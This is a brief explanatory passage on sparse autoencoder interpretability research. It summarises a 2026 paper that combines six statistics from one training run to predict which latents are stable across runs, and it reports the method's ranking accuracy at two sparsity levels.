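Researchers with only one training run can still estimate which latents are likely to recur in others. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines six statistics from a single run to do this. At k = 64, the combination ranked a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one about 87% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which latents to check first, but at k = 256 almost no latents were stable, so there would be few to find.
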